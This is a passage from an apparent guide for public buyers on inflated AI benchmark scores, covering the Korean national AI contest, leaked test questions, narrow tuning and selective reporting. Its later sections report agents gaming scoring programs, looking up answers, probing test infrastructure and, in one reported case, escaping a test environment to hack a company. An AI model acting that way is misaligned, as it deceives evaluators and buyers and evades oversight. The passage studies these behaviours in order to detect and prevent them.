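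The rule for converting index scores into contest points also affected who was eliminated. The published figures fit a rule that made each index point worth a quarter of a contest point. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, the lowest-placed survivor, and would have needed about 13 more index points to catch up. If the ministry had instead given the top team on the index all 25 points and the others a proportional share, and changed nothing else, Motif would have finished with 78.9 points to LG's 77.6, and LG would have been eliminated.

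### Motif's objection

In a formal objection filed in late August, Motif complained about the conversion. According to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, the company pointed out that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four. It asked for detailed scores, the experts' criteria and reasons, and confirmation of whether users had known which company built each model. If they had, a startup might have been hurt by being less famous than LG or SK Telecom. Motif said it was not trying to overturn the result or rejoin the contest.

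The ministry replied that the project valued practical use as well as performance, so it had raised the weight of usability in the expert assessment from 10 to 15 points and given 25 points to users. It had also agreed the criteria with the teams and published them in advance. It released the detailed scores the same day, after the other teams consented.

On 10 September the agency running the contest dismissed the objection. Its notice gave no specific reasons, though the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately, according to *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각* (김, 2026). An official had said the review would focus on whether the procedure was unfair, according to *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"* (서, 2026), so the dismissal is weak evidence about the accuracy of any score.

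Meanwhile Motif was accused of narrow tuning, which people in the industry call "benchmaxing". The accusation concerned AfterQuery, an American firm that finds where a model scores badly and supplies training data and methods to improve it. Industry sources cited by 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, said that AfterQuery had approached teams in the contest around July and suggested that it could raise their scores on particular benchmarks. AfterQuery later announced that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif's model and advertised the model's results on several benchmarks, two of which were in the index at the time.

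Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, denied that the aim was a higher score. He said in an interview with 서 (2026), for *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변*, that AfterQuery sells data on many kinds of task for AI agents (systems that carry out work in several steps). He argued that a generally useful model needs such data, and that the scores rose because the model had become a better agent.

The ministry said that Artificial Analysis had looked for systematic memorisation or overfitting (fitting the test so closely that performance suffers elsewhere) and had found no evidence to establish either. People in the industry objected that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers and cannot tell from them what data went into training. A rival quoted in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) wanted Motif to publish its scores from before and after the collaboration.

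Those figures would show how much the data raised the score, but they would not settle the argument, because Lim and his critics both expect a rise. A better check would be to run both versions of the model on new agent tasks unlike those in the index, where gains from narrow tuning should mostly disappear.

### Why the scores do not prove inflation

The NIA test cannot be used to check whether Motif's index score was inflated, because the two tests measured different things. The index emphasised agents, coding and science. The NIA test covered Korean, safety, reliability, general knowledge and following instructions, along with mathematics and long documents. Motif's model may have been much better than its rivals at coding and slightly worse at Korean. *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* (Kim, 2026) calls the NIA's evaluation "confidential", which might mean that the teams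 could not see the tasks, or only that the results were not yet public, but even secret tasks would not make the two tests comparable.

The scales also differed. On the index, Motif scored 53% more than LG. On the NIA test, Motif's raw score was only 4% below the best, and all four teams got at least 12.7 of the 15 points. If most of the NIA's tasks were easy for all the models, the test would show little of an advantage that a harder test would reveal. The NIA points also weren't proportional to the raw scores, since Upstage had the highest raw score but SK Telecom got more points. Subtracting one set of points from the other would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning.

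Inflation is also a change over time, and Motif has no January score to compare with August's.

Uneven results like Motif's don't prove inflation. LG had the best benchmark total in January and the worst index score in August. By the same reasoning, LG could be accused of inflating its January score, which included ten points from benchmarks matched to its own target. But the August round used different tests, a new LG model and a new competitor, and any of these could explain the drop.

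The user ratings cannot serve as an audit either. Users rated each model through a website that its team had built, so a clumsy website could have lowered the score of a capable model. Motif's average rating from the startup heads was 2.8 out of 5, against 3.6 to 3.9 for the others. The ministry had good reason to care about a gap that large, but it could reflect the model, the website, the company's name or a mixture of these. In November the ministry and the teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names in the third round, according to 김 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*. Hiding names would address any effect of the company's name, but not of the website.

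Opinions differ more on how much weight benchmarks should have. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, proposed using global indices like the AAII only as a pass mark or for 20–30% of the total. He argued that with any more weight, the national budget would end up serving a foreign leaderboard. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (서, 2026) collects this and other proposals. The index already counted for 25% in August, so giving it 20–30% would change little. A pass mark would remove the incentive to keep raising scores above it, but would give teams just below it a strong incentive to raise theirs. An employee of one competing firm told 장 and colleagues that cutting the benchmarks' share automatically gives more weight to experts whose criteria are already unclear. Outsiders can at least check a benchmark score, even though it can be inflated.

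### What ordinary tenders ask for

It is hard to say how often benchmark scores matter in ordinary public purchasing. Nobody appears to have counted the tenders that use them, and none of the evidence here shows that an ordinary contract depended on a public benchmark score.

A tender from Minhang, a district of Shanghai, shows how a government can compare AI bids without using public benchmark scores. The district wanted a platform for running language models across its offices and had a budget of 18.47 million yuan. The scoring table in 上海市闵行区政府采购中心's *闵行区大模型应用能力支撑平台建设项目* (2026) has 100 points, none of which depend on a public benchmark. Bidders can earn up to 24 points for meeting important technical requirements, 15 for their staff and ten for price.

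Bidders could, however, earn two points for each of two certificates from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Each certificate required the bidder's model-management software to reach at least level 4 in one of the institute's assessments. Level 4 worked as a minimum score within the points system, because software at level 5 earned no more points.

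Four points out of 100 could be worth millions of yuan. The lowest bidder gets all ten points for price, and every other bidder gets ten times the lowest price divided by its own price. If two bids were otherwise equal, a vendor with both certificates could charge 18.3 million yuan and roughly tie with a vendor that had neither and charged 11 million. A buyer can do the same calculation for a benchmark score before publishing a tender, to see how strong an incentive the tender would create.

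Another 12 points went to bidders whose hardware and software could run five named models from DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba. If public benchmark scores influenced this purchase, they probably did so earlier, when officials chose those models. A buyer describing the stakes should therefore check how it drew up any list of named models, because a developer can win business through a benchmark score that doesn't appear in the scoring table.

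Research on American local governments also suggests that the influence of benchmarks may be mostly informal. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven cities. The cities bought AI under the same rules as everything else, and employees could get free or low-cost tools without the usual checks. When they do, no official compares scores, but an employee may well pick a tool because of its reputation, which high benchmark scores help to build.

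When governments ask vendors how well a system works, they often get little useful detail. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public bodies, has a standard form that asks vendors 23 open questions about a product, including how they evaluated it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who sell or buy such systems. Vendors often treated the form as marketing, and many answers lacked the evaluation details a buyer would need. The coalition mainly checked that forms were complete and left each government to interpret the answers. A vendor could therefore probably put an inflated score on the form without anybody noticing, but there is little sign that the score would decide the contract.

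### Does government buying add any pressure?

Government purchasing may add very little to score inflation, because developers already compete on famous benchmarks for customers and investors. In that case, a government that starts to use inflated scores would suffer from inflation it didn't cause.

This argument is quite convincing for a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most advanced models. It sells to businesses and consumers around the world, so a single ministry's contract is unlikely to change how it trains its main model. A minimum score may have no effect either. If its models already score 95% on a benchmark, a requirement of 80% gives it no new reason to prepare. But the pressure could grow if many governments adopted the same benchmark, or if the ministry wanted a specially tuned version of the model.

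A few index points could matter more to a firm that depends on state support. In the August results, Upstage in second place led LG in third by only 0.9 points, equivalent to less than four points on the index. The ministry had originally planned to keep two teams after the third round. If that round is equally close and uses the same conversion, four index points could decide which team loses its government-supplied chips. Losing them would hurt a startup such as Upstage more than LG or SK Telecom, which belong to large business groups with other sources of money. The third round has been in some doubt. Nam reports that the government was reviewing the whole project in September, although the science minister said the evaluation would go ahead.

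Still, Motif had other reasons to want a high score. Its 47 points put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, which is excellent publicity for a startup even without a government contest. AfterQuery's approach to the teams is also weak evidence of added pressure. It came shortly before the August evaluation, but a major machine-learning conference was taking place in Korea at about the same time, and the firm may have been looking for customers there anyway.

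The contest probably added more pressure on the NIA test, since few customers outside Korea are likely to choose a model by its NIA score. A frontier laboratory that wanted Korean government contracts could face similar pressure.

A buyer could test whether a tender adds pressure to raise scores by recording when vendors first learned that a benchmark would count. Scores from before that date cannot be a response to the tender. The tender is a likely cause of later gains if bidders' scores rise faster on the named benchmark than on similar ones, while the scores of comparable developers who did not bid show no such difference. This comparison would not show whether the extra gains were real or inflated. Scores may also be inflated even if the tender added no pressure, as they were in the 1991 school district, where teachers faced no formal sanctions.

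## Checking for leaked questions and narrow tuning

If a bidder's score jumps soon after a tender names a benchmark, the model may have become better at the work, its training data may have included the test questions, or its developer may have tuned it narrowly to the test. Some of the checks that help distinguish these causes require the developer's training data, which buyers rarely see, while others require only the ability to query the model.

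### How test tasks reach a model

The simplest way for benchmark questions to leak into a model's training data is through copying. Researchers put a benchmark online so that others can use it, and people copy its tasks into papers, blog posts, forums and code collections. Developers gather training text from the web with automated programs, which pick up these copies. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next piece of text, and the model can end up reproducing passages that appear often enough in its training data.

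Sometimes the answers were public before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each based on a reported problem that a programmer had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The fixes are in the projects' public records, so a model could learn an answer without being trained on the benchmark itself.

Rewording makes copied questions much harder to find. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4, then the leading model, and a standard search for matching text missed the rewordings. The same researchers found disguised benchmark problems in training data written by OpenAI's models. Synthetic data (text written by other models) is therefore a third route for leaks, and probably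 a growing one, because developers now train on a lot of it. If a model has memorised a benchmark, its output can include the questions, and a developer who never downloaded the benchmark can end up training on them.

An AI agent can also find the answer while it takes the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found agents searching the web for published solutions. It also once left a solution in a settings file that agents could open. CAISI distinguishes these look-ups from contamination of training data because they can happen even when the tasks are newer than the model. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an extreme case from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for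 the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Looking for traces of the test

The most direct check for leaked questions searches the training data for short runs of words from each benchmark task. This requires access to the training data, so in practice the developer runs the search and everyone else has to trust the result. The search misses tasks that have been reworded or translated. It can also raise false alarms, since a well-known quotation or a standard legal phrase may appear in both places even if the task never leaked.

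Some benchmark designers put a long random code, often called a canary string, in every file. A developer that wants to keep the test out of its training data can then discard any document that contains the string. Outsiders can check for leaks by giving a model the first half of the string and asking for the rest. No model could guess the rest, so a correct completion proves that some document with the string was in the training data, though it may only have been an article about the benchmark. A failure proves very little, because people who copy tasks often omit the string, and the original bug reports behind a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified never contained one.

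A cleverer test looks at the order of the questions. Suppose a benchmark's questions sit in one file in no particular order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor measures how probable the model finds the file as published, then repeats the measurement for *m* random shuffles. If *k* of the shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, the chance of such a strong preference in a clean model is

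p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to any of 99 shuffled orders, *p* is 1 in 100. Even in small models, Oren and colleagues could detect a 1,000-question test that had appeared only a few times in the training data.

This method is attractive because the auditor knows how often it will wrongly flag a model as contaminated. But the auditor needs the probabilities that the model assigns to a text. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model (one whose files are free to download), though many commercial services hide them. The test misses questions that reached the model one at a time, in a different order or in different words. If the designer sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, even a clean model might give the published order a higher probability, so the auditor should shuffle only within each group. The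 result is a probability of contamination, which a buyer can't convert into points to deduct from a score.

Other probes need only ordinary access to the model. One hides an answer option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 supplied the hidden option for 57% of the questions in MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge. A model can easily guess some options from the others, so the figure overstates memorisation by an unknown amount.

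In a similar test, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of a software bug and asked which file contained it. Their paper, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, reports a best accuracy of 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that models had memorized some of the benchmark, but the benchmark's projects are also unusually famous, and a model that knew a project well from legitimate training data would also guess its files more accurately.

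### Fresh questions

None of these checks measures how many points the leak added to the model's score, which is what a buyer most wants to know. To measure that, somebody has to write new questions and see whether the model does worse on them.

The classic example is GSM1k. By 2024 nearly every developer was reporting results on GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic word problems. Zhang and colleagues (2024), mostly at the data company Scale AI, created 1,205 new problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote them without help from language models, which might have repeated memorised problems. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in a solution and the size of the answers, checked that people found them about equally hard, and kept the new problems private.

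Several model families did worse on the new problems at nearly every model size. The largest drop was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in the revised version. For a model that scores about 80% on both sets, the standard error of the gap is roughly 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce a drop of 2 points but is very unlikely to produce one of 8.

Most of the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen. Zhang and colleagues also measured how probable each model rated the text of GSM8k. Models that gave it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Memorisation therefore seems to explain part of the inflation, but much of the variation must have other causes, perhaps training on very similar problems.

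This check is the most useful one for a buyer because the only access it requires is the ability to ask the model questions. It takes more work than the others because someone has to write new questions and show that they are no harder than the old ones. It also cannot identify how the leak happened and, like the parallel form in the 1991 school study, it can miss narrow tuning.

GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest because its problems are far too easy for current models. More recent evidence comes largely from tests of agents, where several things can leak besides the wording of the questions.

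### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having programmers check 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500. Its scores became a standard figure in announcements of new models. An agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and has to fix it. A scoring program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some check that the problem is gone, and others that nothing else has broken.

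In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to two problems, one that makes scores too low and one that makes them too high.

The scores were too low because some of the tests rejected correct work. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a new function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention. An agent could repair the fault correctly and still fail because it chose another name. In another task, the tests covered three faults but the description covered only one.

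The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which a strong model had struggled with. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still well above the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

The scores were too high because models had memorized some of the answers. OpenAI began to suspect this when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these required a setting called "edit_only" that was not in the task description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added such a setting in about version 4.1 and guessed that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

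OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a GPT-5.2 chat model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave details of a task's description and repair from only the task's identification number.

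The two faults made each other worse. A flawed task requires something that can't be known from its description, so a model that has seen the original fix has a large advantage on it. Solving 31 of these tasks adds 6.2 percentage points to a score, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Differences of that size between leading models could therefore come largely from what was in their training data, although GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by guessing correctly.

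OpenAI's evidence doesn't quite establish its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work. The questioning showed that all three models had memorised something, but OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected or how many points memory added to each model's score. The examiner could also see the official answer and might have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. The audit does show that nobody can tell how much of a small gain is real, which is reason enough for a buyer to ignore small gains.

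Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs the test without a network connection and deletes each project's history from after the problem was reported. These steps prevent an agent from looking up the repair, but they don't affect what a model memorised in training, so even a carefully supervised test can produce an inflated score if the tasks are old and public.

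### A replacement that lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built in much the same way. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there, and no model could recite a complete repair. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 bad tasks, and software engineers found 249.

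The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. It could have done this without having seen the answers, because some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, and a model may guess an unstated requirement from the style of the surrounding code. But it may also have seen the answers, and the score alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

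The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index in the Korean contest, had already found copying on SWE-bench Pro. Some models had taken the correct solution from a project's stored history instead of working it out. The firm replaced SWE-bench Pro with a different test in its index of coding agents in mid-June, and the order of the leading agents changed. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook a version of Anthropic's Claude Code that scored 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

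Codex may have been the honest competitor, or it may have been better at the new test, which differed from the old one in more than its security. The lesson for buyers is that changing one component of a popular index was enough to reverse the order of two leading products.

### Practice without leakage

A developer can tune a model narrowly to a benchmark without training it on any of the test questions. The training can instead use thousands of similar questions, the answer format, or whatever else scores well under the scoring program. Text searches and memory probes check for leaked questions, so they will not detect this kind of tuning.

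Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured the effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by comparing more than 50 open-weight models on MMLU and GSM8k. Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 17 points higher on GSM8k than older models trained with the same amount of computing. This looked like progress in how models are built.

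The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before each test, using multiple-choice questions for MMLU and worked mathematics problems for GSM8k. The older models caught up with the newer ones, which should have stayed ahead if they were better learners or knew more. The newer models had very probably already received this kind of practice.

They also changed the format of two other tests. When a model had to judge how likely each possible answer was as a continuation of the question, newer models did no better than older ones. When the same questions appeared as MMLU-style multiple choice with lettered options, newer models scored higher. Both formats required the same knowledge, so the newer models' advantage seems to have come from familiarity with lettered options.

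A buyer could compare bidders by giving their models equal practice before testing, but this requires either the model files or a vendor service for training the models further. Someone also has to assemble suitable practice material and pay for the computing. The method shows how models compare after the same preparation, but not how much of a vendor's original score came from tuning. A ministry that plans to use a model as delivered may care more about what it can do on the first day than about its potential.

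Whether practice counts as inflation depends on the buyer's purpose. If a ministry's staff will mostly ask multiple-choice questions, skill with lettered options is useful. Motif's chief executive made this kind of argument about training on agent tasks, and it is reasonable up to a point. A score gain is inflated to the extent that it disappears when the same work takes another form.

Tuning to the scoring program can be harder to defend. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four project maintainers whether they would accept repairs that the SWE-bench scoring program had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. A developer could therefore train for the tests without improving the work, and a buyer would see only the rising score.

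### Agents that get round the test

While taking a test, an agent may on its own exploit a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has built it. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, call this cheating. They distinguish looking up solutions from "grader gaming", in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Cheating in this sense need not involve an intent to deceive.

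CAISI used language models to search the records of its past evaluations, and people confirmed each successful case. The figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
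| SWE-bench Verified | Got past the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (attacks on known software flaws) | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench task, an agent was supposed to exploit a specific flaw to send a server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success. Several models from two companies found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that weak tasks are as much to blame as the models' behavior.

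These averages hide differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, all five cases of bypassing the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which ran 498 tasks, and they added one percentage point to its score. Both look-ups came from OpenAI's o3 and added 0.4 points to its score. The other three models had no confirmed cases. One point would decide a contract only in a very close competition. On this evidence, cheating during the test was a minor source of inflation for the models of 2025.

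More recent results are much more worrying. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every record. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. One model's score was about five times its honest score.

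That percentage is a share of successful runs, while CAISI's is a share of all runs, so the two are not directly comparable. As a share of all runs, Kouremetis's figure is about 15%, still some fifty times CAISI's rate on Cybench. Newer models may be better at finding shortcuts, and the two teams differed in their tasks, their safeguards and probably in how strictly they judged. Even so, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

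Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure, Kouremetis's measure of the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than they had without one. The models also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure.

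The most recent comparison across developers comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. It gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. The table combines its published figures with others that InternetUA reports from the same test:

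| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google's three models range from 8% to nearly 63%, so a vendor's name is a poor guide and a buyer needs a figure for the exact model on offer.

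A cheating rate is not an inflation rate. A model gains points only on tasks that have a loophole, and only if it would otherwise have failed them. As a rough guide, if every attempt at a loophole works,

extra score = share of tasks with a loophole × chance that the model uses it × chance that it would otherwise fail

Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's tasks have loopholes, and the bidders' models would fail half of those tasks without cheating. A model that uses a loophole 60% of the time gains 6 points, and one that does so 1% of the time gains 0.1. Neither would gain anything on a benchmark without loopholes, so a wide spread in cheating rates distorts a ranking most when the benchmark has many of them.

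### Closing the loopholes

Evaluators can do a great deal about look-ups but much less about memorisation. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the changes the centre made after its review. The centre now runs coding tests entirely offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites, since real security researchers also consult references. It also recommends deleting stored histories that reveal the answer and adding secret tests with different values to catch agents that have written the expected results into their code.

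These precautions should match how the assistant will be used. A ministry that wants an assistant with web access learns little from testing it offline. But if the test answers are on the web, an online test shows only that the assistant can find them. The ministry can avoid this problem by using new tasks whose answers haven't been published.

Someone should also review the records of what each agent did. A long test can produce too many for people to read, so CAISI has several language models flag suspicious runs, which people then check. The flagging works better when the models are given the intended solution to each task. This review requires full records, which a vendor may be reluctant to hand over, and it cannot detect a memorized answer that leaves no sign in the record. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' published records that they had been running SWE-bench Verified offline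 while CAISI had been running it with internet access, so the two sets of scores were not comparable, although they had appeared to be.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks. Since the evaluator knows where each shortcut is, software can count how often a model takes it without anyone having to judge whether a strange solution was honest. The count leaves out any shortcut that the evaluator did not plant.

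A buyer who cannot run these checks can still ask whether somebody else has. The software researcher Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no ranking deserves trust without published audit results, checks for leaks and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. The second score is particularly helpful because it helps measure the problem. If a model scores 80% overall and 65% on the tasks that survived an audit, the buyer can ask the vendor about the gap, although the surviving tasks may also be harder.

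### Does the ranking survive?

The strongest evidence against worrying too much about public benchmarks comes from image recognition. For years researchers had tuned their programs against the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and many people suspected that the gains were partly an illusion. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

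Every program did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. A one-point lead on the old test became, on average, a lead of slightly more than one point on the new one. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest and most heavily tuned programs should have lost the most, but they did not. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder and that the progress was real.

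Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) strengthened their case in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. They found that errors in matching the difficulty of the two sets had made the new one harder than intended. After they corrected for this, a drop of 11.7 points shrank to about 3.6. An auditor who had treated the whole raw drop as score inflation would have overstated the inflation about threefold.

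The evidence on whether language models behave the same way is mixed. In the GSM1k study, most leading models kept their scores, as the ImageNet result would predict. But some model families lost several points while others lost none, a gap large enough to change the order of close competitors. Kouremetis found much larger differences, with one model's score inflated fivefold and another model not cheating at all.

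One likely reason is that nearly all the ImageNet programs were trained on the same photographs, which did not include the test photographs. Developers of language models each choose their own training data and rarely disclose it, so one may have trained heavily for a benchmark that another ignored. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave 61 models the same relevant training before each of 24 benchmarks. Rankings that had contradicted one another across benchmarks then agreed much more closely.

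That both supports and limits the ImageNet finding. Benchmarks can rank language models consistently if the models have been prepared equally, but those in a tender have not been, and an ordinary buyer can't make bidders do so. A large lead on a public benchmark probably still reflects some real difference in ability, since few of the measured gaps on fresh questions exceed ten points. A lead of two or three points could easily come from a difference in preparation, so a buyer choosing between bidders that close together needs questions neither has seen.

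## Checking for selective reporting

A vendor can also gain two or three points without training on the benchmark, by running many tests and publishing the best result. The published score is accurate, but the buyer never sees the results the vendor left out. The vendor may have been able to choose the benchmark, the model version, the test setup, the number of attempts at each task, and the rival models shown beside its own.

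### The best of ten

Suppose a vendor has ten versions of a model, and each would get 78% of all relevant tasks right. On a test of a little over 400 questions, chance gives their scores a standard deviation of about 2 points, so some versions will score 76% and others 80%. If the vendor publishes only the highest score,

expected best score = true level + c × standard deviation

where *c* depends on the number of versions. These values assume that the chance errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution:

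| Versions tested | c | Expected gain if the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

With ten versions, the vendor can expect to publish a score of about 81%, 3 points above the true level. Under the invented ministry's 80% rule, a single version would have a 16% chance of passing, but there would be an 82% chance that at least one of the ten passed.

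This bias can arise even if all ten versions have clean training data, because it comes only from picking a winner after seeing the scores. Text searches and memory probes for leaked questions would therefore miss it. To detect it, an evaluator can retest the winner on new questions, where its earlier luck does not carry over and its expected score goes back to 78%.

In practice the gain from luck may be smaller. A vendor usually tests all ten versions of a model on the same questions, and questions that happen to suit one version will tend to suit the others. This shared luck moves all ten scores together, so the vendor gains nothing from it by picking the highest. If it accounts for half the variance, the gain from picking the best of ten falls from 3.1 points to 2.2.

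Versions can also differ in ability. If their true ability also had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten would score about 4.4 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would reflect a real difference in ability. A buyer therefore benefits when a vendor tries many versions and sells the best one. But if the vendor advertises the score it used to choose that version, the score will tend to overstate the version's ability. A vendor can avoid this by choosing the version on one test and reporting its score on another.

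### Llama 4

The best-known case of choosing a version involves Chatbot Arena, a public ranking now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. A model that scores 100 points higher than a rival should win about 64% of the votes between them.

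In April 2025 Meta launched an open-weight model called Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch text, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), praised Maverick's performance for its cost and cited "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on the Arena, LMArena's ranking based on human votes. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But people could only download a different version, which didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard version ranked 32nd when The Decoder (2025) checked a week after the launch.

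Meta had labelled the version experimental, so its sentence was accurate if read closely. A buyer who read it quickly would have expected the model ranked second and received the one ranked 32nd. The drop in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because neighbouring models often had almost the same score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release on a composite of many benchmarks.

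Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, January 2026). Insiders rarely provide such evidence, though LeCun was leaving the company and openly critical of it. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) treat the case as a warning sign but accept that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove.

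### Private testing on the Arena

A developer could test several versions of a model on Arena under false names, withdraw the weak ones and publish the score of the one it preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on the main Arena in March 2025, before the launch, and 43 including those in the separate ranking for image tasks. Google had ten on the main Arena between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

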